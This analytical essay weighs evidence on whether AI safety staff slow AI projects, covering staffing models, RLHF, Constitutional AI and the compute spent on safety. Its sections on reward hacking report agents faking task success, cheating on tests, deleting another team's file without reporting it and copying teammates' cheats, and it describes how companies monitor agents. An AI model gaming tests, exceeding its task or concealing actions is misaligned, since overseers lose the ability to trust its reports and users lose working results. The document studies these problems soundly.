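# Do safety and ethics staff slow AI projects? The evidence, and how companies organise safety work

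## The claim that safety staff slow AI projects, and how to test it

Many companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems employ people whose main job is to keep those systems from doing harm. Safety staff find, measure or reduce harm from an AI system. They include researchers in alignment (making a system behave as intended and stay responsive to human oversight), evaluators who test for dangerous abilities, and engineers who build safeguards. Ethics staff assess how a system affects users and society, including questions of fairness, privacy and misuse; companies often call this work "responsible AI". Some technology leaders say safety and ethics staff add little engineering and slow everyone else. Others say a company without them releases systems with mistakes in them and then spends longer fixing those mistakes.

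Elon Musk put the sceptical case in February 2026. His rocket company, SpaceX, had just acquired xAI, which he also runs and which makes the chatbot Grok. Field (2026), in The Verge's *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, had quoted a former employee who called safety "a dead org" there. When Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, posted some quotations about xAI on the social network X, Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety" and that it was not "some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He added that Tesla, his car company, and SpaceX have no safety teams and make the safest car and the safest rocket. Mowshowitz reproduces the reply in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*.

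Musk supports some checks on AI development. In July 2026 he proposed that the leading AI companies give one another a week or two of access to their models before release, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. In September he endorsed a call from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, to pace AI development, according to Legum (2026) in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* His February complaint was only about specialists inside a company who form a department of their own.

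### Three claims that people run together

Critics often claim together that safety staff do little engineering themselves, that they slow the engineers, and that a separate safety department changes nothing. Each of these claims could be true while the other two are false. For example, a specialist who writes no code may still save the engineers a month by finding a fault early. Another may write excellent code but delay a release for just as long over a minor fault.

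In his reply to Mowshowitz, Musk claimed only that separate departments change nothing. He discussed speed elsewhere that week. On February 11, he told xAI's staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration," according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). He also said that some people had left in a restructuring meant to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. He did not blame safety staff for delay in either remark, so it is inaccurate to cite him as saying that they slow projects.

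The addition also fits badly with what he did say. A department with no power cannot hold back a release, so it cannot delay one by much. It can still waste engineers' time with meetings, forms and requests for data for reports that nobody acts on. Someone could consistently believe that a safety department wastes engineers' time and changes no decisions. But they would then lose hours rather than months, and giving the department some power could fix the problem as well as closing it could.

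There is a serious argument for Musk's position. The engineers who built a system usually know best how it can fail, and a separate department lets them treat those failures as somebody else's concern. If the department exists mainly to reassure outsiders, the company reassures them without making its systems safer, which is arguably worse than doing neither.

Mowshowitz agrees that safety needs to be everyone's job, but says that companies still need a dedicated safety team, just as they do for security, testing, recruiting and compliance. There are other arguments for specialists. Looking for rare and serious failures is a skill, and an engineer who does it for an afternoon before each release will do it worse than someone who does it all year. An engineer with a deadline is also a poor judge of whether their own work is ready. And faults are easiest to fix before other people have built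 on them. On this view, safety staff speed a project up, because engineers who skip a check early on have to do the same work later, after customers have started using the product.

Musk's position also depends on whether ordinary engineers can raise a safety problem without harming their careers. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that he complained repeatedly to his supervisors about safety in the development of Grok. He says xAI wrongly fired him in September 2025, before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on the subject, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). This is one party's account, and xAI still had safety staff at the time, so the case does not test the arrangement Musk was defending. In general, though, objecting to a release is harder for an engineer, who obstructs his own team by doing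 so, than for a safety specialist hired to raise such objections.

Mowshowitz replies that Tesla and SpaceX do have safety teams. Tesla has an environmental, health and safety team, and SpaceX has teams for flight safety and mission assurance. The Tesla example is weak, because a team with that name normally looks after workers and factories rather than the design of the car. The SpaceX teams are much closer to what Musk said did not exist. Mowshowitz also denies that Tesla makes the safest car, but his evidence is weak, because it consists of four chatbots naming other makes.

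### Kinds of role, and what counts as output

Part of the disagreement is over who counts as safety staff. In an undated job advertisement, *Manager, Safety Operations*, xAI sought someone to lead "Safety Operations Analysts" who train and refine Grok to enforce the company's terms of service. Those analysts are safety staff if they spend most of their time reducing harm from Grok, but not if they mostly handle customer support, which the advertisement also mentions. xAI could therefore have safety staff without having a safety department.

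Safety and ethics specialists can hold three kinds of role:

- In an embedded role, the specialist works inside the team that builds the product and usually shares its deadlines.
- A separate team has its own managers, outside the product and research teams that it examines.
- In an advisory role, a person or board gives opinions that the project may ignore.

Musk's phrase "fake department with no power" describes a team that is both separate and powerless, but a separate team can have stop authority, the formal power to halt training or a release. Without that power, it is close to an advisory board, whatever its title. A specialist embedded in an engineering team may have no formal power but still change a great deal, because he is present when the engineers choose a design. Evidence that powerless departments achieve little would therefore not count against separate departments in general.

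The claim that safety staff slow a project also needs a definition of what they slow. A project's output covers both speed (the time to a usable release) and quality (how well the release works and how rarely it fails). If a team releases in 26 weeks and then spends 15 weeks on rework (repairing, withdrawing or rebuilding what it released), the time to release understates how long the work took.

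### A simple model of the time to a sound release

A short formula puts the three claims side by side. Let T be the expected time, in weeks, until a project has a sound release, meaning one that works and needs no further serious repair:

**T = W/(E + cS) + d + pR**

W is the amount of work in person-weeks, E the number of engineers and S the number of safety staff. A safety worker does c times as much engineering work as an engineer, so c = 1 means the same amount and c = 0 means none. Review adds d weeks. The chance of a serious failure is p, and repairing one takes R weeks, so the expected repair time is pR weeks.

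Each claim is about one or two of these quantities. "They do little engineering" means c is near zero. "They slow the engineers" means d is large, or c is below zero because safety staff take up more of the engineers' time than they save. "Separate departments change nothing" means p does not change.

The following numbers are invented, only to illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a project needs 1,300 person-weeks of work and a serious failure takes 15 weeks to repair. With engineers alone, the chance of a serious failure is 0.2. With four safety staff, it falls to 0.1, but their review adds one week.

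| Staffing | Building | Review | Expected repair | T (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 engineers | 26.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 29.0 |
| 46 engineers, 4 safety staff, c = 0 | 28.3 | 1 | 1.5 | 30.8 |
| 46 engineers, 4 safety staff, c = 1 | 26.0 | 1 | 1.5 | 28.5 |
| 50 engineers, 4 safety staff, c = 0 | 26.0 | 1 | 1.5 | 28.5 |
| 54 engineers | 24.1 | 0 | 3.0 | 27.1 |
| 46 engineers, 4 powerless safety staff, c = 0 | 28.3 | 0 | 3.0 | 31.3 |

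Replacing four of the fifty engineers with safety staff who do no engineering (c = 0) delays the project by almost two weeks. If the four do as much engineering as the people they replaced, the project finishes half a week sooner. The project finishes at the same time with or without the swap when c is about 0.76, meaning a safety worker does roughly three quarters of an engineer's work on the product. With c = 0, the swap starts to save time only if a failure takes about 33 weeks to repair instead of 15. At 15 weeks, it delays the project even if the four prevent every failure, because lost building time and review add 3.3 weeks, while preventing every failure saves only 3.0 weeks of expected repair.

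The result changes if the company keeps its fifty engineers and hires the four safety staff on top. The project then takes 28.5 weeks even if the new staff write no code (c = 0). In this case, extra staff save time whenever the review takes less time than the expected repair it prevents. Here the review takes one week and prevents an expected one and a half weeks of repair, which saves half a week. That saving disappears if each of the four also takes up about a quarter of an engineer's week with questions and requests.

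This comparison favours safety staff, however, because the company has paid for four more people. It could have hired four more engineers instead, and 54 engineers would finish in 27.1 weeks. The four safety staff would need a c of about 0.73 to match that. So whether safety staff "slow" this imaginary project depends heavily on what the company would otherwise have done with the posts, which people in this debate seldom specify.

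The last row of the table is Musk's "fake department", which does no engineering, delays nothing and prevents nothing. It is the slowest of the six arrangements, entirely because it leaves the project four engineers short.

### What the formula leaves out

Adding or removing four engineers would change the length of a project by less than W/(E + cS) predicts, because work does not divide evenly among staff. A training run takes as many weeks as the computers need, however many people are waiting for it. New staff need teaching, and they give everyone more colleagues to keep informed. Growing from fifty people to fifty-four, an 8 per cent increase, raises the number of possible pairs by 17 per cent, from 1,225 to 1,431. Review may also delay a project by less than its full length. If evaluators test one version while the engineers improve the next, d includes only the days on which the engineers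 are waiting.

Averages also don't show how long the worst delay could be. A one-in-ten chance of losing 15 weeks and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,500 weeks both add 1.5 weeks to T, but a company might not survive a delay of 1,500 weeks.

T's most serious omission is harm to people outside the company. When users had Grok digitally undress people in pictures, those people were harmed, but T would reflect this only to the extent that xAI stopped to fix something. A company that ignores a failure has an R of zero, so it scores better on this measure. T can therefore test the claim that safety staff slow projects, but it can't show whether a project should have gone faster.

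### Why comparing companies does not settle the matter

Comparing a company that has a large safety department with one that has none is not a reliable test, because a third factor may affect both the size of the department and the speed of the company's projects. This is called confounding. For example, a company with plenty of money can afford more engineers, computing power and safety staff, and it may release better models sooner because of the extra engineers and computing power. Causation can also run backwards. A company may hire safety staff because it has just had an embarrassing failure, in which case its safety department and its bad record will appear together even though the department didn't cause the failure.

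xAI is a good example of how little such a comparison can tell. Its safety staff left at about the time of the SpaceX merger and the restructuring. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who left in the same week, had led both research and safety, as Nolan (2026) reported in *X-odus*, so a single departure took something from each side of the comparison. By the middle of March only two co-founders remained, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*. Wayt, in *The SpaceXAI Exodus*, counts more than 50 researchers and engineers on the Grok models who have left since the acquisition. Musk himself said that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, in a post that Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) quoted.

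Grok's progress after all this won't show whether the lack of a safety department helped or hurt, because so much else changed within a few weeks. Musk's supporters can still credit the missing department if Grok improves quickly, and his critics can blame it if Grok falls behind, but neither conclusion would be sound.

Tesla and SpaceX are no better as evidence for the other side, because cars and rockets have safety rules and outside inspectors that AI models mostly lack. Musk offers NASA's trust in the Dragon spacecraft as proof, but NASA certified Dragon before regular crew flights began, so someone outside SpaceX with the power to refuse was checking the work.

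Outsiders also have trouble seeing how much safety work a company does. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without any safety reports, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. A missing report may mean that the company ran no safety tests, or that it ran them but didn't publish the results, and a researcher studying how safety work relates to project speed would have to guess which.

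### What a good test would need

A convincing test would compare similar projects with and without safety staff, preferably inside one company, so that money, managers and computing power are much the same. The safety staff should be assigned at random. Otherwise managers will send them to the riskiest projects, and they will seem to cause the problems they were sent to fix. A company with too few safety staff for every team could do this fairly cheaply by drawing lots for which teams get them first, then comparing those teams with the ones still waiting.

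The researchers would need to fix the type of role and its powers in advance, since a result about embedded engineers is weak evidence about a review board. They would also need to specify what the other projects get instead, either nothing or the same number of extra engineers. Measurement would have to continue after the release, because if the researchers stopped on release day, they would record all of the review delay and none of the later repairs. They could not rely on the safety staff's own lists of faults, because people whose job is to look for failures find more of them, which could make the projects with specialists appear more dangerous. Reports from users and outside testers would be a fairer measure.

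Even then, some of the effect would spread to the projects without specialists. If a safety engineer writes a testing tool that every team adopts, those projects improve too, and the measured difference shrinks. This is a particular problem in AI companies, where many products run on the same underlying model.

Finding enough projects is a harder problem. A trial would need about 200 projects in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in p from 0.2 to 0.1 at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Differences in speed can be even harder to detect. If the finishing times of otherwise similar projects have a standard deviation of six weeks, detecting the half-week gap between 29 and 28.5 weeks would take more than 2,000 projects in each group. No company trains nearly that many flagship models, so a trial would have to use small projects, such as product features or minor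 model updates. Its results might not apply to the large projects that people argue about.

Neither Musk nor Mowshowitz cites a trial on AI projects or any other kind of project. Musk argues from two companies he runs, and Mowshowitz largely from a third company. It is more practical to look for evidence on each variable in the formula separately. The things safety researchers have built provide evidence about c, and release schedules provide some evidence about d. Records of failures, and of what companies spent repairing them, give at least a rough idea of p and R.

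## What safety researchers have added to AI models

Companies don't publish figures for c, a safety worker's engineering output relative to an engineer's, so the best evidence is what safety teams have built. Their best-known product is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for desired outcomes. In RLHF, the reward comes from a second model trained to predict what people prefer.

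### How RLHF works

It is hard to write a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two. RLHF takes advantage of this in three steps:

1. People compare outputs. The model produces two outputs, and a person picks the better one.
2. A reward model learns their preferences. This second model gives each output a score, and training adjusts it until its scores predict the choices people made.
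3. The original model trains against the reward model. It produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

For the second step, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used a standard formula for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), then:

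**P(a person prefers A) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))**

If outputs A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50 per cent chance that a person prefers A. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73 per cent, and if it scores three points higher, 95 per cent. If people keep choosing B although A has the higher score, training lowers A's score and raises B's. The reward model can then score far more outputs than people could review. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the system did.

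### From simulated backflips to InstructGPT

In those experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained systems to play Atari games and move simulated robots, not to use language. Contractors compared video clips one or two seconds long. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for backflips by hand, but the backflip it produced was less elegant.

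Three of the six authors worked at OpenAI and three at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. OpenAI described the work as representative of its safety team and said that DeepMind's safety team had collaborated on it. Safety was not necessarily the main job of all six; Shane Legg, for example, was a co-founder of DeepMind. Christiano and colleagues credit earlier researchers with the basic approach of learning from preferences, and describe their own contribution as making it work with modern neural networks on much harder tasks. This is largely an engineering achievement, which makes it good evidence about c.

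Five years later, OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word of web pages. GPT-3 was poor at following instructions. Jan Leike of OpenAI told Axios (*An AI to follow instructions*, 2022) that if asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might bring up gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. To fix this, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) hired 40 contractors. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked competing answers to 33,000 prompts, and these rankings were used to train the reward model. Finally, the researchers used the reward model's scores to train the language model further on 31,000 prompts. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

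Contractors who compared the models' answers preferred those from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion, they preferred its answers 85 per cent of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. The extra training took less than 2 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-3.

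GPT-3 was easy to beat because it hadn't been trained to follow instructions. When the researchers added worked examples to GPT-3's prompt, InstructGPT's win rate fell from 85 to 71 per cent. The raters were also following OpenAI's guidelines on what makes a good answer, although a separate group who had supplied no training data agreed with them. Some versions of InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on standard language tests, so the model that raters prefer isn't always the more capable one. But customers wanted models that followed instructions, and in January 2022 OpenAI made the new models the default for developers who bought access, according to its *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022).

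InstructGPT was a project of OpenAI's alignment team, which Leike and Ryan Lowe led. Paul Christiano, another of its authors, had earlier run the company's language model alignment team, according to Filan's (2021) podcast interview with him. For the people on this project, c was far from zero.

### Whether others would have built it anyway

Christiano himself plays down RLHF's commercial value. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he argued that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that other people would increasingly have turned to RLHF anyway. He credits ChatGPT to a team under John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who he thinks would have done "this or something else equally good".

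A commenter on the post disagreed, saying he thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that Anthropic was the only other leading laboratory to have set up its own version in the meantime. He also noted that Schulman had safety motives too, so Schulman's team is a poor example of what people with no interest in safety would have done. InstructGPT's results give his view some support. Raters preferred it about 73 per cent of the time to a model that had only imitated good answers, a larger gap than "nearly as well" suggests.

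The dispute matters less than it seems for estimating c, because someone else would also have done most engineers' work later. If we discount RLHF for that reason, we should discount the engineers' work too, and the comparison between them may hardly change.

Several commenters thought RLHF research might have done harm by speeding up AI. One guessed that ChatGPT had brought roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Technology leaders make almost the opposite complaint about safety researchers, that they slow AI down.

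### Constitutional AI and other successors

RLHF needs tens of thousands of human judgments, and a company that changes what it wants from a model may have to collect them again. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, replaced the human judgments about harm with an AI model's judgments, based on 16 short principles written by the researchers. One principle was to choose whichever of two responses a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

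The training had two stages. In the first, a model that would help with almost anything answered prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. It then criticised its own answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it. After four rounds for each prompt, the researchers trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, that model produced pairs of answers, and another model judged which was better under one of the principles. This produced 182,831 comparisons about harm without human raters. The researchers added 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a reward model on both sets, and then used reinforcement learning as in RLHF.

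Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful than equally helpful models trained with ordinary RLHF. The older models often gave stock refusals to sensitive questions, while the new ones almost always engaged with the question and explained any objection. This also makes the product better, since customers with legitimate questions get answers.

However, the comparison somewhat favoured the new method. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer explanations to evasive replies when both were equally harmless, but the older models had learned from raters who had no such instruction and tended to reward evasion. Too much training also made the new models preachy, and some answered hostile questions by telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Even so, the method helps engineers because they can change the model's aims by editing a list instead of commissioning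 new labels.

It is harder to tell how much credit safety staff deserve here, because the paper lists all 51 authors under Anthropic without naming their teams. Two of them, Tom Brown and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also worked on the 2017 paper. Anthropic describes safety as its purpose, so the distinction between safety staff and engineers may not mean much there.

By 2026, developers had extended RLHF in other ways too. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University introduced direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on people's choices. Since late 2024, companies have relied heavily on rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of code passes its tests. Anthropic still uses a constitution, but it is now a long document rather than a short list. Safety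 teams were not responsible for all of these changes, and the Stanford work shows that useful alignment methods can come from outside companies.

### Reward hacking and honesty

A model that earns rewards from automatic tests may learn to pass the tests without doing the work. This is called reward hacking, and safety researchers noticed it early. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes a Pong-playing system that, after people stopped giving it feedback, learned to hit the ball back and forth for ever instead of trying to win. At OpenAI, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

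The same fault now wastes users' time. When a programmer asks an AI agent to repair some code, a fix that passes the tests but doesn't work can be worse than a reported failure, because the programmer may not discover the problem until later.

While training GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. OpenAI then tested the model with questions about images that had been removed from the prompt. Its earlier model o3 confidently described the missing images 87 per cent of the time, while GPT-5 did so 9 per cent of the time. Anthropic had reported a similar improvement in May 2025. Its Claude 4 models were 65 per cent less likely than Claude Sonnet 3.7 to take shortcuts on tasks where shortcuts were easy to take.

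Both companies compared a new model with an old one, and much else had changed between the two, so some of the improvement may have come from greater ability. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) doubts that ability is the whole explanation. It found that cheating is "substantially shaped" by how a company trains a model, including its alignment training, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

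No one has yet solved the problem of models cheating on tests. AISI ran each model 475 times on tests of hacking skill and counted as cheating any shortcut that broke the rules or went outside the task. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The differences between the three could be due to chance. Asking the models about it afterwards was little help, because AISI found that they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

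### What Gray Swan's cheating rates can tell us

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison covering 20 models. To measure cheating rates for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Gray Swan's researchers gave agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, recorded the share of runs in which each agent cheated, and averaged the results. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. This is a safety fault, because the agent crossed a boundary, and also a product fault, because no customer wants an agent to do this.

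| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The size of a company's safety staff can't explain all the differences in these results. The seven lowest cheating rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, and xAI, which lost its safety staff early in the year, is near the bottom. But Google has the worst result, although its DeepMind laboratory has had a safety team since at least 2017. Two of Google's own models also differ widely, with Gemini 4 Neon cheating about an eighth as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash.

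Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an older generation, which might explain some of that gap. But Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen belong to the same generation, and Gray Swan dates its reports on them only six days apart. Hydrogen still cheated more than twice as often as Neon. Size, training tasks and the effort spent on each model could all matter, and a count of a company's safety staff wouldn't measure any of them. Safety staff may still have lowered some of these rates, but we can't tell from the table how much was due to their work and how much to everything else that went into the models.

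Small differences at the top of the table also mean little, because an agent that cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario, and never in the other 24 scenarios, would score 0.8 per cent.

A low rate of cheating may not last in other settings either. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had succeeded, 94 per cent of them cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent did. A company that uses agents in teams could therefore see far more cheating than a test of single agents suggests.

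### Is this just capability research under another name?

Some critics accept that safety teams have produced useful methods but deny that the methods have much to do with safety. On this view, a company's ordinary engineers could have developed RLHF if asked to make a model more helpful.

The best evidence for this comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). *Safetywashing* gave 26 chat models a capability score, based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and measured how closely their results on various safety tests correlated with it. On every safety test, a higher score meant a safer model. A correlation of 100 per cent would mean that the models ranked in exactly the same order on the safety test as on capability.

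| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's view | −66.8% |
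| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for bioweapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average. About half of the safety tests mostly measured capability, so a company could train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". They also say people often count research as safety research simply because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it.

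This is a fair criticism of how people talk about InstructGPT, since two of its main gains were in the kinds of qualities that MT-Bench and TruthfulQA measure. But it doesn't support the claim that safety staff do little engineering. If RLHF is really capability research, then a safety team did very good capability research, and critics can't consistently say that safety teams add nothing to the product.

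The correlations are also weaker evidence about particular methods than they look, because they compare different models, mostly of different sizes. Ouyang and colleagues compared versions of the same model with and without the extra training, and their small model beat one more than a hundred times larger. More capable models may generally do better on MT-Bench, but greater size can't explain the small model's win.

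The results at the bottom of the table are a reason to employ specialists. More capable models were worse at resisting flattery and jailbreaks and had more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, so a company that only made its models more capable would have made these problems worse. Ren and colleagues tested models that are now long out of date, so the exact numbers will have changed, but the results suggest that work on capability alone would not have fixed every safety problem.

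Much of the disagreement is about two different questions: whether safety staff do useful engineering, and whether a company is getting safer. To answer the first, we should count everything safety staff build, whatever we call it, and RLHF is excellent evidence that their engineering is useful. It is more doubtful evidence that a company is getting safer, because there we should count only improvements that greater capability would not have brought anyway, whichever team made them.

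### Famous cases and ordinary hires

A better objection is that these examples are all successes. People rarely write about the safety projects that came to nothing, and the typical safety worker did not help invent RLHF. Many ethics staff write no code, and for them c may well be near zero.

Christiano largely agrees. He expects safety research to contribute a small part of total progress in capability, because safety researchers are few and aren't trying to speed AI up. He also points out that alignment research had nothing to do with two of the most important advances behind modern language models. Google's language researchers developed the transformer, the type of neural network these models use, and OpenAI's Alec Radford introduced the practice of first training it on large amounts of text.

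Rare successes can still raise the average a lot. Suppose, as an invented example, that one safety worker in twenty produces as much as fifteen engineers and the other nineteen do no engineering. The average c would then be 0.75, almost enough to break even in the earlier staffing example. A large laboratory with hundreds of safety staff could rely on that average, but a small company that hired four such people at random would have about an 81 per cent chance of getting none of the exceptional ones.

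RLHF and Constitutional AI therefore show that safety staff can do valuable engineering, but they aren't enough to estimate c for the next person a company hires, which depends mostly on the job. An alignment researcher who trains models may do as much engineering as anyone else at the company. A policy specialist probably won't, and has to justify the position by preventing failures instead.

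## The staff, computing power and model performance that safety work uses

Safety work takes resources from a project even if it never delays a release. Safety staff fill posts that could have gone to engineers, and their tests and monitors run on chips that could have trained a model. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can also make it worse at other things. Companies publish few figures on these effects, but enough to show roughly how large each one is.

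### How many people work on safety

*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, March 2026) roughly estimates staffing at the leading AI companies and suggests that everyone working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is about 3.4 per cent of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees.

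Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three. That would leave only about 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together, which seems low given Anthropic's focus on safety. Olson may have defined safety staff narrowly, but Mentat says the column doesn't define a safety role.

A different definition could change the total a lot. A count of two or three people at xAI presumably leaves out the "Safety Operations Analysts" in its job advertisement. A former OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2024) meant a narrower group, people "primarily focused on thinking about AGI safety and preparedness". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) Including non-technical work, such as policy, can almost double the number. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents work on technical safety and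 500 on non-technical safety, across the whole field and not only in companies. Mentat gives no separate figure for ethics staff, so it isn't clear how many of the 373 work on ethics.

The share also depends on which other employees we count. OpenAI had about 4,500 staff in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report that Evans (2026) cites. Many of the new staff will be selling the product. Epoch AI, a research group, found that sales and related jobs had grown within a year from 18 to 28 per cent of OpenAI's vacancies, and from 17 to 31 per cent of Anthropic's. Vacancies are a poor guide to existing staff, but they can illustrate how much the choice matters:

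| Whom we count | Safety staff | All staff counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies | 373 | 11,000 | 3.4% |
| OpenAI in March 2026 | 200 | 4,500 | 4.4% |
| OpenAI without sales staff, if they were 28% of employees | 200 | 3,240 | 6.2% |
| OpenAI at 8,000 staff, if it hired nobody for safety | 200 | 8,000 | 2.5% |

The share that excludes sales staff is the most useful for judging whether safety staff slow engineering, because a company that closed its safety team to speed up a project would presumably hire engineers instead. At 6.2 per cent, a project with fifty posts would have about three safety staff. If they did no engineering, the building work in the earlier example would take 27.7 weeks instead of 26. At 3.4 per cent, it would take 26.9 weeks.

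These figures leave out the time that engineers spend answering safety staff's questions, which could be a larger burden. Anthropic has published figures on how it monitors its AI agents, which IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). In August 2026 an automatic system checked more than a billion decisions by agents and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags around 100,000 records of completed work each week, but only the 50 or so most urgent go to a person. Machines do nearly all of this checking, so it relies far more on computing power than on staff time.

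### The computing power that monitoring uses

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference (running a trained model to produce outputs) that it monitors, and said that this figure varies substantially between kinds of work.

The monitoring works in stages. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity for every token, or short piece of text, that it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and look at the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that an alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

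OpenAI requires this for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Reinforcement learning counts as inference here because a model has to produce answers before training can reward them. For Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, the rule covered all inference with tools.

People could easily misread the figure as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. The increase in total inference is:

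**extra inference = share monitored × 0.20**

If OpenAI monitored 30 per cent of its inference, and monitoring added 20 per cent to the computing for that share, its total inference computing would rise by 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06, or 6 per cent. If inference were half of all its computing, the company's total computing would rise by 3 per cent. The 30 per cent and one-half shares are invented. OpenAI did not say how much of its computing it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

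A company with spare chips could absorb a 6 per cent increase without slowing down. Without spare chips, it would get about 5.7 per cent less useful inference from its existing ones, since 1/1.06 is 0.943. A research group whose work OpenAI monitored in full would lose about 17 per cent. An OpenAI spokesperson said the cost comes from internal research and won't be passed on to customers, so the company's researchers are most likely to notice it.

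The 20 per cent also leaves out the effort and delay involved in building stronger barriers between OpenAI's research systems and the internet. OpenAI says this took substantial engineering work, and it paused some training while the work was done.

### Computing power for safety research

Safety researchers also need chips for their experiments. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of its research and development compute between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic published the estimate as part of *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that AI companies report such figures publicly.

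One week may not be typical, and Anthropic warned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model, so its share of compute doesn't measure the total effort. A safety researcher might spend a month reading a model's answers and use almost no computing power. But the share of compute is the right figure for judging whether safety work slows other people down. If Anthropic had given the whole 6 per cent to its other researchers, they would have had about 6.4 per cent more computing power.

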